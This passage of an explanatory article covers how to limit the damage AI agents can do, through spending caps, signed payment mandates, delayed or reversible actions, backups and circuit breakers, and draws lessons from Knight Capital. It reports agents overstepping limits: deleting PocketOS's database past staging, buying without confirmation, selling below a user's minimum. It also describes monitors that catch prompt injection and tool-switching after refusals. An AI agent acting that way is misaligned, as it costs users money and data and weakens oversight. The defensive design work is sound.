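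Putting rules first also saves time and money, because the model has less to review. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with three levels. Fixed rules handle every action, a model reviews the unclear ones, and an agent that can read files but not change anything investigates the hardest. The model reviewed 13.8% as many actions as the rules handled, and the investigating agent 1.37%. The monitor also keeps a record of what it has refused during a session, so it can detect an agent trying to get the same result with a different tool. In a test with instructions hidden in add-ons for a coding agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.55% to 2.61%, while the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.78% to 83.05%.

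The shop could handle its refunds in the same way. The three fixed conditions would come first, and a model would then read the customer's complaint and either accept it or pass it to staff. A convincing lie might fool the model, but the customer could get back no more than the $150 paid for order 17. The same lie might work on the customer's other orders, though, and none of the three conditions limits the total refunded across them.

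## How can spending and transactions be capped?

If the agent's refunds are capped at $1,000 a day, a customer who makes false complaints could get at most $1,000 in a day, however many orders they lie about. The payment provider can enforce the cap by tracking the total refunded, without knowing which complaints are true.

Spending limits differ in what they count, and each leaves a different gap:

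| Limit | Example | What the check needs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | No payment above $25 | The amount of this payment | Any number of $20 payments |
| Per period | No more than $1,000 a day | A running total | One wrong payment of $900 |
| Per payee | Only listed suppliers, $300 a month each | The payee's identity and a total for each | The wrong goods from a listed supplier |
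| Per purpose | Only printer paper | A reliable record of what the money buys | Paper that nobody needs |

Purpose is the hardest of these to enforce, because a bank can see who receives the money and how much, but rarely what it buys. Payment systems therefore check a rough proxy for purpose. When Mastercard announced its scheme for agents in 2025, it planned to let users set purchase limits and allowed categories, according to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*. But an agent limited to supermarkets can still buy gift cards there. A list of approved items is more exact, but usually only the seller can check the basket against it.

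### The token bucket

A common way to limit totals is the token bucket, which network engineers also use to limit traffic. The "tokens" here are units of allowance, not credentials. The agent starts with an allowance B. The system deducts each payment from the allowance and refuses any payment larger than what remains. The allowance refills at a steady rate r, up to B.

This gives a firm limit on spending in any interval of length t. Over the interval,

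spending = allowance at the start + refill − allowance at the end

The allowance at the start is at most B, the refill is at most r × t, and the allowance at the end can't be below zero. So

spending ≤ B + rt

The payment agent from earlier sends five wrong payments of $20 every second, so it loses $36,000 in the six minutes a person needs to stop it. If it had an allowance of $500 that refilled at $100 an hour, it could lose at most $510 in that time, because only $10 would refill in six minutes.

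| Limit | Loss in 6 minutes | Loss in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36,000 | $2,880,000 |
| $25 per payment | $36,000 | $2,880,000 |
| $500 allowance, refilled at $100 an hour | At most $510 | At most $1,300 |

The cap of $25 per payment has no effect, because every payment is for $20. With the token bucket, the agent spends its $500 on 25 payments within five seconds. The bucket then takes 12 minutes to refill enough for another payment, so the actual loss after six minutes is $500. A slower response still increases the loss, but by at most $1.67 per extra minute instead of $6,000.

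These numbers suit an agent that normally spends little. Suppose instead that an agent's job is to pay out $100 a second, and one payment in fifty is wrong. The refill rate would have to be at least $360,000 an hour to let the good payments through, which would let the bad ones through too. The bad payments would total $57,600 over an eight-hour day, the same as with no cap. A cap protects best when an agent's ordinary spending is far below what it could spend if it went wrong.

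Many products use a simpler cap that resets after a fixed period. Fluxapay's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, the documentation of a wallet for AI agents, describes a monthly cap that can be set for each agent and resets on the first day of each month. An agent with a $1,000 cap could spend $1,000 just before midnight on the last day of the month and another $1,000 just after. The token bucket has no such reset, so its bound holds whenever the interval starts. Fluxapay also treats a limit of 0 as "no limit", so a user who enters 0 to stop an agent from spending would remove the cap instead.

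### When two requests arrive at once

Like the two simultaneous refunds on order 17, parallel payments can get past a correct limit if the system reads the balance in one step and changes it in another. Suppose two agents share a budget with $100 left, and each wants to spend $80:

1. Agent A's request reads the balance: $100.
2. Agent B's request reads the balance: $100.
3. The system compares A's $80 with $100 and pays.
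4. The system compares B's $80 with $100 and pays.

The agents have now spent $160, which is $60 over the budget, even though the system checked both payments. A person would be unlikely to trigger this by hand, but agents that send many requests in parallel will eventually do so, and an attacker can do it on purpose.

The remedy is to reserve the money in one indivisible step, before paying. Instead of asking for the balance, the program sends the database a single instruction:

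subtract $80 from the balance, but only if the balance is at least $80

The database carries out such instructions on the same record one at a time. A's instruction leaves $20, so B's changes nothing and the program refuses B's payment. Only one payment goes through, whichever instruction arrives first and however close together they arrive.

If A's payment fails, the program makes the reserved $80 available again. If the payment provider doesn't answer, the program can't tell whether the payment went through. It has to keep the money reserved until it finds out, because releasing it too early would let the agents spend it twice. A retry should carry the same reference number as the first attempt so that the provider can recognise it and doesn't pay again.

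### Many agents, one budget

Separate caps add up. If a company runs 50 agents, each with a $500 allowance that refills at $100 an hour, together they can lose up to 50 × $510, or $25,500, in six minutes. That isn't far below what a single uncapped agent lost in the example. This worst case is fairly plausible because copies of an agent usually run the same model with the same instructions, so a fault in one may well appear in all of them at once.

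Dividing one $500 allowance equally among the 50 agents would leave each with $10, too little for a single $20 payment. The company would do better to keep a shared total as well as the separate caps, and require every payment to fit within both. Any agent can then make an ordinary payment, but no agent can exceed its own cap, and all 50 together can lose no more than the shared allowance. The shared total has to use the same indivisible step because many agents draw on it.

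An agent can get around a spending cap if it can open another wallet or start a helper agent with a fresh allowance. Any allowance it gives a helper should be deducted from its own.

### Signed mandates

If a company controls both the agents and the account they pay from, it can keep these totals itself. But a consumer's shopping agent deals with sellers and payment firms that have never heard of it, so they need proof of what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed records of the user's authority. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is taking over AP2's development.

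AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses separate mandates for what the agent may buy (the Checkout Mandate) and how it may pay (the Payment Mandate). If the user is present, they approve the finished order. If not, they approve "open" mandates, which contain conditions, and the agent later signs "closed" ones for a particular order.

A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair, from one seller, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. Several parties then check the order:

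1. The user approves the conditions on a screen that an ordinary program controls, with no language model involved. The agent receives the signed mandates.
2. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The seller sends a signed description of the order, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to it.
3. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the amount, payee and other payment conditions before it releases a payment token. The card network may check them too.
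4. The seller checks the order against the approved items before completing it.
5. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order before it processes the payment.

AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Planted text might lead the agent to choose a worse seller from the approved list, but it can't raise the $200 limit.

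The $200 limit doesn't prevent repeated purchases. It applies to each payment, so a manipulated agent might sign two orders under the same open mandates and buy two pairs for $398. AP2 calls this "double spend" and forbids agents to do it. The credential provider, network and payment processor "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to, so the duty falls on the side that the designers trust least. As a remedy, the designers suggest letting ordinary code control the agent's signing key and inspect each mandate before signing it.

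For repeated purchases, AP2 has a budget condition that caps cumulative spending. Whoever checks it must keep a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate and refuse any payment that would push the total over the cap. As with any other budget, the total must stay correct when requests arrive simultaneously. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present* describes one product that verifies AP2 payments and records budgets and recurrence limits as evidence, but does not yet enforce them across payments. A checker like that would not stop an agent from exceeding a signed budget of $1,000, though the signed budget may help the user win a dispute afterwards.

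### Card schemes and single-use tokens

The card networks build their limits into the card number. In the schemes Mastercard and Visa announced in spring 2025, the agent gets a token, a number that substitutes for the user's real card number. Mastercard also registers and authenticates agents before they can buy anything. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI agreed to connect Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict sellers and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Global News reports that agents would be able to use the cards only at sellers OpenAI has approved.

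When a seller charges a card, the request goes through the card network to the bank that issued the card, so the network or the bank can refuse a charge that breaks a limit before any money moves. But neither normally sees which items are being bought. If an agent buys the wrong shoes from an approved seller at a permitted price, the charge will go through and the customer will have to seek a refund. Fortune (2026) reports that banks worry about these cases and about customers who deny having authorised a purchase. Visa will handle the disputes.

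A payment token can be restricted much more tightly than a card. In 2025 Stripe, a payments company, introduced a token limited to one seller and the total of one shopping basket. *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Stripe's wallet for agents, which can also limit a token by amount, currency and seller, and the agent can use each token only once. A thief who copies an $80 token for one shop can't use it at another shop or spend more than $80.

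A token like this limits spending per transaction and per payee, but not in total, since an agent that obtains a hundred $80 tokens can spend $8,000. Stripe leaves the total to the user, who has to review every request before the agent gets a token. Stripe plans to add spending limits later.

### What Dots and Muse enforce

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents that launched in September 2026, both require approval for each purchase. Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering to US Pro subscribers in November. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network issues a substitute number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after this approval. The bank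 or the seller's fraud system may still decline the charge.

OpenAI does not yet let users set their own spending limits, but it expects to let them set limits by amount, category or period and approve purchases in advance, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

Requiring a person to approve every purchase also slows the agent to human speed. At 16 seconds per decision, the median for conventional prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, someone who approved everything would let through 22 payments in six minutes. At $20 each, that is $440, a little less than the token bucket allows. But the person has to be present for every payment. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls it unlikely that people can stay in the loop for all agent actions, and lists consent to multiple transactions among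 the biggest open issues.

Muse works in a similar way. In the US, it can pay through Stripe's wallet, and the user approves each total in the chat. If a shop doesn't accept the wallet, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. In Britain, where Muse arrived on 24 November, Meta promises that users will approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected a store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Muse pays there with the customer's bank card, and warns that a card number given to an agent has no built-in ceiling. This is true of ordinary card numbers, which are limited only by the card's credit limit or balance, but not of the single-use cards in the US.

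Days earlier, in a test that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran, an agent had ordered nine mini pizzas under a mandate with Lloyds Bank that set a maximum per transaction and per month. The agent had none of the account's security details. The mandate is much closer to a true cumulative cap, although one pizza order is little evidence of how well it would hold up under attack.

The fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet is an enforced limit, because the payment network doesn't issue a number to pay with until the user passes it. Requests for permission from OpenAI's Dots agent depend instead on how the model behaves. *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports OpenAI's 2 December announcement that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, while still checking before important actions.

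Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian account of an Associated Press story, reports that the AI assistant Muse proposed selling an item for $100 less than the user's stated minimum. Meta acknowledged the error. The marketplace could have prevented it by storing the minimum and rejecting any lower offer, which takes a one-line comparison.

### Registered wallets for agents

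So far, each cap belongs to one company's product. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton suggests building such limits into the financial system as a whole. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations, but the post gives personal views, not Bank policy.

The argument starts from the fact that an agent with money can do much more than one without. It can hire people, rent computers or buy advertising. Payments are also easy to count, and most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and payment firms that can see and block them. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Denton proposes that regulators could:

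- require the registration of wallets that agents control;
- manage more closely the software interfaces through which agents reach financial services;
- restrict what the wallets may pay for, or cap the number and value of their payments;
- have unusual payments flagged and escalated;
- prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

People's own accounts would stay as they are. If the fears about agents proved exaggerated, regulators could relax the rules. Denton considers this an advantage over controls that are harder to undo.

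Registration would help with the problem of separate caps. If each wallet had a known owner, a regulator or network could add up the spending of all that owner's agents, including those from different companies. But a bank would first have to know which accounts agents control. An agent that logs in as its owner looks much like the owner, and people who want to avoid the caps have a strong reason not to register. Denton responds, borrowing from sanctions, that enforcement only has to be good enough to create obstacles.

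An agent might also use cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity still runs through regulated finance, and that agents would need exchanges to convert between crypto and ordinary money. Even decentralised networks tend to develop a few large hubs where authorities can apply controls. This argument seems convincing for an agent that wants to rent an office, but less so for one that buys computing power from a seller who accepts crypto.

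Wallet rules would not prevent harm that involves no spending, such as an agent's deletion of the PocketOS database. Denton therefore goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale".

The post also mentions a Washington Post journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip. A $25 cap per payment would have blocked this purchase, but not the thousands of $20 payments sent by the other agent.

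### Large payments and repeated losses

Any cap tight enough to be useful will sometimes block a legitimate payment. An agent with a $500 allowance can't pay a $2,000 insurance bill, and if the bill is due at midnight, the user could lose their cover.

Payment systems can handle such exceptions one at a time. Fluxapay asks for a one-time approval when a payment would exceed the monthly cap. Under AP2, the seller or credential provider can return an error that requires the user to return and approve the order personally. The approval should name the insurer and the $2,000 and leave the ordinary cap in place. People sometimes approve requests carelessly, but approving this one would cost them at most $2,000.

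The other option in Fluxapay is to raise the limit and retry. This is riskier because raised caps, like widened permissions, tend to stay in place. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello of the technology firm SHI calls on providers to build in automatic expiry. For example, a raised cap could revert to its old value the next morning.

The more serious objection is that a bounded loss can happen repeatedly. The token bucket that limits the faulty agent to $510 in six minutes allows $2,900 in a day and $72,500 in 30 days, because it keeps refilling. A slow fault may never reach the limit. An agent that pays one fake $20 invoice every hour loses $14,400 in 30 days, and its allowance is full again 12 minutes after each payment.

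A second cap over a longer period prevents much of this loss. If the agent also can't spend more than $3,000 in any 30 days, the loss from either fault stops at $3,000, and the fake invoices reach that limit after a little over six days. If the fake supplier isn't on the list of approved payees, the agent can't pay even the first invoice.

The company can also stop refilling the allowance when it runs out, and restart only after someone has checked the payments. The fast fault then costs about $500 however long the person takes to respond. But a legitimate burst of spending that uses up the allowance also leaves the agent idle until someone responds, so the allowance has to cover the busiest hour the company expects.

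None of these caps limits total spending across customers. If 10,000 people use the same shopping agent, each with the $500 allowance, and one faulty update affects them all, they could lose a total of $5.1 million in six minutes without anyone exceeding a personal cap. The agent's provider, or the payment firm behind it, would need to limit customers' combined spending, though that limit would also stop agents that were working correctly.

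## How can actions be delayed or made reversible?

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't recover money already paid. If a system delays making an action final, a person can cancel the action during the delay with little or no loss. The delay comes after each request, so the agent can still send requests as fast as before.

### How long the delay has to be

Suppose a system holds each payment for a fixed time before sending it. When a person stops the agent and cancels the waiting payments, the only money lost is from payments whose hold has already ended:

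loss = actions per second × value per action × (response time − delay)

If the delay is longer than the response time, the loss is zero.

The faulty agent that sends $100 a second loses $36,000 in the six minutes a person needs to stop it. Holding each payment for five minutes cuts the loss to $6,000, and holding it for ten minutes prevents any loss. In both cases, the person has to cancel the queued payments as well as stop the agent. Otherwise all 1,800 payments still go out when their holds end.

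A delay much shorter than the response time does almost nothing to limit losses. With the slower fault, which costs $57,600 before anyone notices it at the end of the day, a ten-minute hold would save only the last $1,200.

Even a long delay can be too short. If an agent deletes something at 6 pm on a Friday and the system permanently erases it 48 hours later, someone who returns at 9 am on Monday is 15 hours too late to restore it. The system should therefore notify a person when the delay starts, through a channel the agent can't access, because an agent that tidies its owner's inbox could archive an emailed warning.

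### Delayed deletion and what Railway changed

Delayed deletion, often called soft deletion, marks data as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore the data by removing the mark.

Abdelwahab reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its website's 48-hour undo period to requests made by programs. Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups and plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab summarizes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

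The new rule would probably have reduced the PocketOS incident to a short outage, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, well before the 48 hours ran out. The database would still have become unavailable immediately, so bookings would have failed until someone restored it.

Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem can't happen again may be true of deleting a whole volume, but an agent can also destroy the data inside one. docrocket-mad asked for help on Railway's support forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command removed a group of tables from a live database. The volume still existed, so the 48-hour delay didn't apply. A reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups.

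A delay is useless if the agent can skip it. The credential an agent uses to schedule a deletion should not also let it shorten the wait or erase the data immediately.

### Payment holds

A bank or company can hold only payments to new payees, where fraud and mistakes are more likely, because holding every payment would delay wages and urgent bills. In the earlier example of an agent that pays a fake supplier $20 every hour, a 24-hour hold on the first payment would let the company check one unfamiliar name before any money left.

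If nobody checks the payment and it goes through by default, the supplier becomes a known payee and the agent can lose $14,400 over the following 30 days. If the bank cancels unchecked payments by default, no money is lost, but someone has to approve every legitimate new supplier. As with any approval prompt, people may answer carelessly, though they only have to answer once per supplier. A company could reasonably let small payments through by default and cancel large ones.

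*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning cancellation windows before an agent goes into use. It also argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

### Working on a copy

An agent can also make its changes on a copy, and a person or program can inspect them before applying them all in one step. Railway's website already did this for changes to a project, such as adding a service or removing a database. But the service itself has to enforce this staging, or an agent can bypass it, as PocketOS's agent did.

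Databases have a similar feature called a transaction. A program opens a transaction, makes several changes, and then either commits them, which makes them all permanent, or rolls them back, which discards them all. If the program crashes halfway, the database discards the unfinished work.

Agents often can't roll back changes because their tools commit each one immediately. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool for SQLite, a widely used database program. The tool had committed each update by the time it returned a result, so a later rollback had nothing to undo. Waghmare and Sufi could restore the old values only because they had saved them beforehand.

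Restoring saved data can erase legitimate changes made after the save. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a further legitimate edit, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

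Copying also takes time. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that copied a 250-megabyte project before the agent changed it. The system rolled back all 20 failures in the test, but installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, an increase of 39%, although the paper reports 14.5%.

### Compensation and the safest order

A database can't roll back a charge that another company has made to a card, but a compensating action, such as a refund, can offset it. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem gave the name "saga" to a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order.

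Suppose a customer wants to exchange the item in order 17 for one that costs $60 more. The agent has to update the order record, charge the card and email a confirmation. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions, and this job has one of each:

| Step | Remedy if a later step fails | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Update the record | Roll back the change | Nothing |
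| Charge $60 | Refund $60 | Two entries on the customer's statement, perhaps a fee |
| Send the email | None, only a correction | The customer has read a false confirmation |

The safest order is to write the record first, then charge the card, and send the email last. Nothing can take back the email, so no step that might fail should come after it. If the charge came before the record, the shop would have to refund the customer whenever the new item was sold out. If the record comes first, a declined card requires only a rollback, which the customer never notices.

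Suppose that 2% of cards are declined and 1% of record changes fail. In 1,000 exchanges, sending the confirmation email first would produce about 30 false confirmations. Charging the card first and sending the email last would require about 10 refunds. The safest order avoids both problems, except in the rare cases where the final commit fails.

The program running the agent could carry out the exchange like this:

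1. It opens a transaction and changes the order without committing.
2. It charges the card. If the bank declines, it rolls back the change and stops.
3. It commits the change together with the text of the email, which it stores in a table called an outbox. If the commit fails, it refunds the charge.
4. A separate program sends the emails in the outbox and retries any that fail.

The database saves the order and the confirmation email in one step, so a crash can't leave a changed order with no email waiting to be sent. But the database may lock the order until the bank responds. A busy shop might instead save the order as "awaiting payment" and cancel it if the charge fails.

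### GoEx

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to give agents an undo function. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it, so an agent should often act first and let a person check afterwards. This is safe only if the person can undo the result or tolerate the worst outcome. Their program, GoEx, therefore combined undo with "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach.

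When an agent sends a request to a web service, GoEx looks in a table for a request that reverses it. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEx records whether the reversal worked. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions the table covers.

GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. A model can write a reversing command, which GoEx tests on a small imitation of the database. GoEx can also keep the transaction open until the user commits it, which is more reliable but can make other users wait.

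GoEx relied on restricting credentials for actions it could not undo, such as sending email. It chose which credentials to provide by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. This is crude, since it could presumably provide a bank's credentials for a request that mentioned the bank only in passing.

Patil and colleagues did not measure how often recovery worked. They give deleting a Slack message as one example of undo, but the recipient may have read the message before it is deleted.

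*NaSh* (2025) proposes that services provide the undo function themselves and give an undo deadline with every response. To undo a task that combines several services, an agent would have to act before the earliest deadline. If it has 24 hours to cancel a flight but only one hour to cancel a hotel, it has one hour to undo the whole trip. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment.

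### How well newer systems recover

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent changes files on a hidden copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole before applying or sending anything. This can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as an agent that reads a password in a log, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a chat channel.

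In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it took effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

Another test covered recovery from five scripted failures, in 15 trials. Cordon restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left stray files behind and never allowed work to resume. Adding a clean-up command allowed work to resume in 12 trials, but Git could not restore changed file permissions. When the user approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds with Cordon and 25.55 seconds without it, an increase of 23%.

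*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with holding back irreversible actions. In its holiday-booking example, the agent reserves the hotel, flight and car immediately because it can cancel them, but Atomix holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded.

The researchers made a task fail in five different ways, 100 times each, and counted the emails that should not have gone out:

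| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero, but needed more code for each tool.

Holding back emails doesn't by itself help an agent finish its work. In another test, the researchers made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time. The agent cleanly completed 17 of 30 retail tasks with Atomix and 16 with saved states, no real difference. With most other methods, it completed no more than two.

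Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it has to send two emails and the second fails permanently, it has already sent the first.

The mislabelled email shows how much these systems depend on someone classifying each tool correctly. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of 536 tools (21%) as irreversible, whereas Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actual tool calls were irreversible. The difference may be because agents mostly use the harmless tools. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter.

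### Rewinding the agent

An agent may repeat a mistake after a system restores its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work with notes on what went wrong. Agents that could rewind finished 30% of 50 stuck runs, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued. On the full set of 82 engineering tasks, rewinding with notes raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewinding without notes was less successful than not rewinding, with a rate of 51.2%.

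In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would probably have followed again after being restored.

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working folder. If it rewinds an agent to a point before the agent paid an invoice, the payment still stands, and the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A reference number can prevent this, but the model may write a new number when it rewrites the request. The host should therefore assign the number and record it outside the state that it rewinds.

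### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups are the last resort when a delay has run out or an action has bypassed it. Under the guidance that Help Net Security summarised, backups should be immutable, meaning that nobody can alter them, and stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them. Railway's offsite copies met these requirements, but PocketOS's own backups didn't.

A backup restores data only as it was when the backup was made, so a company that backs up every night can lose almost a day of work. It also needs to keep backups for longer than it takes to discover a problem. If an agent has been corrupting a few records a day for six weeks and the company keeps 30 daily backups, every backup contains some of the damage.

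### Disclosure, speed and unwatched delays

Backups and refunds can't undo a disclosure, so any delay has to come before the information is sent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data someone has already copied. A 30-second hold on outgoing email might help someone who spots a wrong address as they click "send", but it is too short for someone who needs six minutes to notice what an agent is doing.

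Delays add up when each step depends on the last. Holding each of twenty steps for ten minutes adds more than three hours, while preparing all twenty on a copy and holding them once adds only ten minutes. But an agent can't prepare a whole negotiation in advance, because each offer depends on the other side's reply. Some actions also become more dangerous with delay. A bank should block a stolen card immediately, even if it sometimes blocks the wrong one.

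A delay only postpones harm unless someone reviews the action before it takes effect. Having the agent check its own work is a poor substitute for human review. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents' records contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

A fixed rule can do some of the monitoring. In one of Cordon's tests, an agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder where it had permission to delete files. Because the deletions were still held in the hidden copy, Cordon could count the files, find too many, and cancel the command before it deleted any of the originals.

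## When should a system stop itself, and what have financial markets learned?

A rule that cancels one suspicious command still lets the agent send the next. A circuit breaker automatically halts the whole activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. A kill switch also immediately stops an agent or a whole class of agents, but a person usually has to trigger it, which means someone must first notice the fault and decide what to do. A circuit breaker can avoid those delays if it measures something the fault changes.

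### Designing a breaker

Anyone who builds a circuit breaker for the shop's refund agent has to settle five things:

1. What to measure. Refunds per minute, counted by the payment provider, is the obvious choice.
2. Where to set the threshold. A low one stops faults early but also stops the agent on busy days.
3. What to halt. Blocking refunds alone lets the agent keep answering questions. Withdrawing its credential stops everything it does at that provider, and also stops any other agent that shares the credential.
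4. Who may restart it. The agent must not be able to. An automatic restart spares customers a long wait, but if the fault is still there, the agent starts paying out again.
5. What to do with actions already in the queue. The system can cancel them, hold them for review or let them finish. Letting them finish means that money keeps leaving after the halt. If the system cancels them, staff need a list, since the shop owes some of those customers a refund.

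The halt also has to work without the agent's cooperation, as killing the processes on Summer Yue's computer did.

Claude Code's auto mode already contains a small breaker, its cap on the number of blocked actions.

### False alarms and late stops

Suppose the shop's genuine refunds average five a minute over an eight-hour day, arrive independently, and are for $40 each. A breaker counts the refunds in each minute and halts the agent when the count reaches a threshold. The table shows how often ordinary business would trip the breaker, and how much the shop would lose to two faults. The fast fault adds one wrong refund every second, starting at the beginning of a minute. The slow fault adds an average of six wrong refunds a minute.

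| Halt at | False alarms | Loss from the fast fault | Average loss from the slow fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds in a minute | 15 a day | Up to $400 | About $360 |
| 15 refunds in a minute | One every nine days | Up to $600 | About $1,600 |
| 20 refunds in a minute | One in 6,000 days | Up to $800 | About $26,000 |

If the shop faced only fast faults, it should choose a threshold of 20, which costs at most $400 more than a threshold of 10 and eliminates nearly all the false alarms. But the slow fault rarely produces 20 refunds in a minute, so it would run for well over an hour on average before the breaker tripped. A threshold of 10 catches the slow fault quickly, but it also halts the agent 15 times a day when nothing is wrong. Staff would probably soon restart it without looking, much as people click through approval prompts.

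Adding a second breaker that counts refunds over a longer period works better than compromising on one threshold. The number of refunds in the last 60 minutes would normally be around 300 and would practically never reach 400. The slow fault would bring it to 400 after about 100 wrong refunds, or $4,000. The shop could keep the threshold of 20 a minute for fast faults and still have almost no false alarms.

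Real requests don't arrive independently, so these figures are too optimistic. A product recall could triple the number of refunds in an hour and trip both breakers. The shop could avoid this by comparing refunds paid with refund requests received, because a recall raises both numbers and a faulty agent raises only the first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had no such comparison in the program that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August 2012 that program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

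The program was a router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from customers and split each into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched Power Peg on after that, it would send child orders without stopping.

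In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's servers but not the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg.

Over about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

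People had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight's technology team also made the problem worse while trying to fix it. With the router still sending orders, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A circuit breaker would have halted the router first, so that staff could diagnose the fault afterwards.

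The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls:

- Nothing adequately compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders.
- The firm had no overall capital limit that automatically stopped new orders.
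- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades and sent no alerts. It didn't display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them. In heavy trading it fell behind and showed wrong figures.

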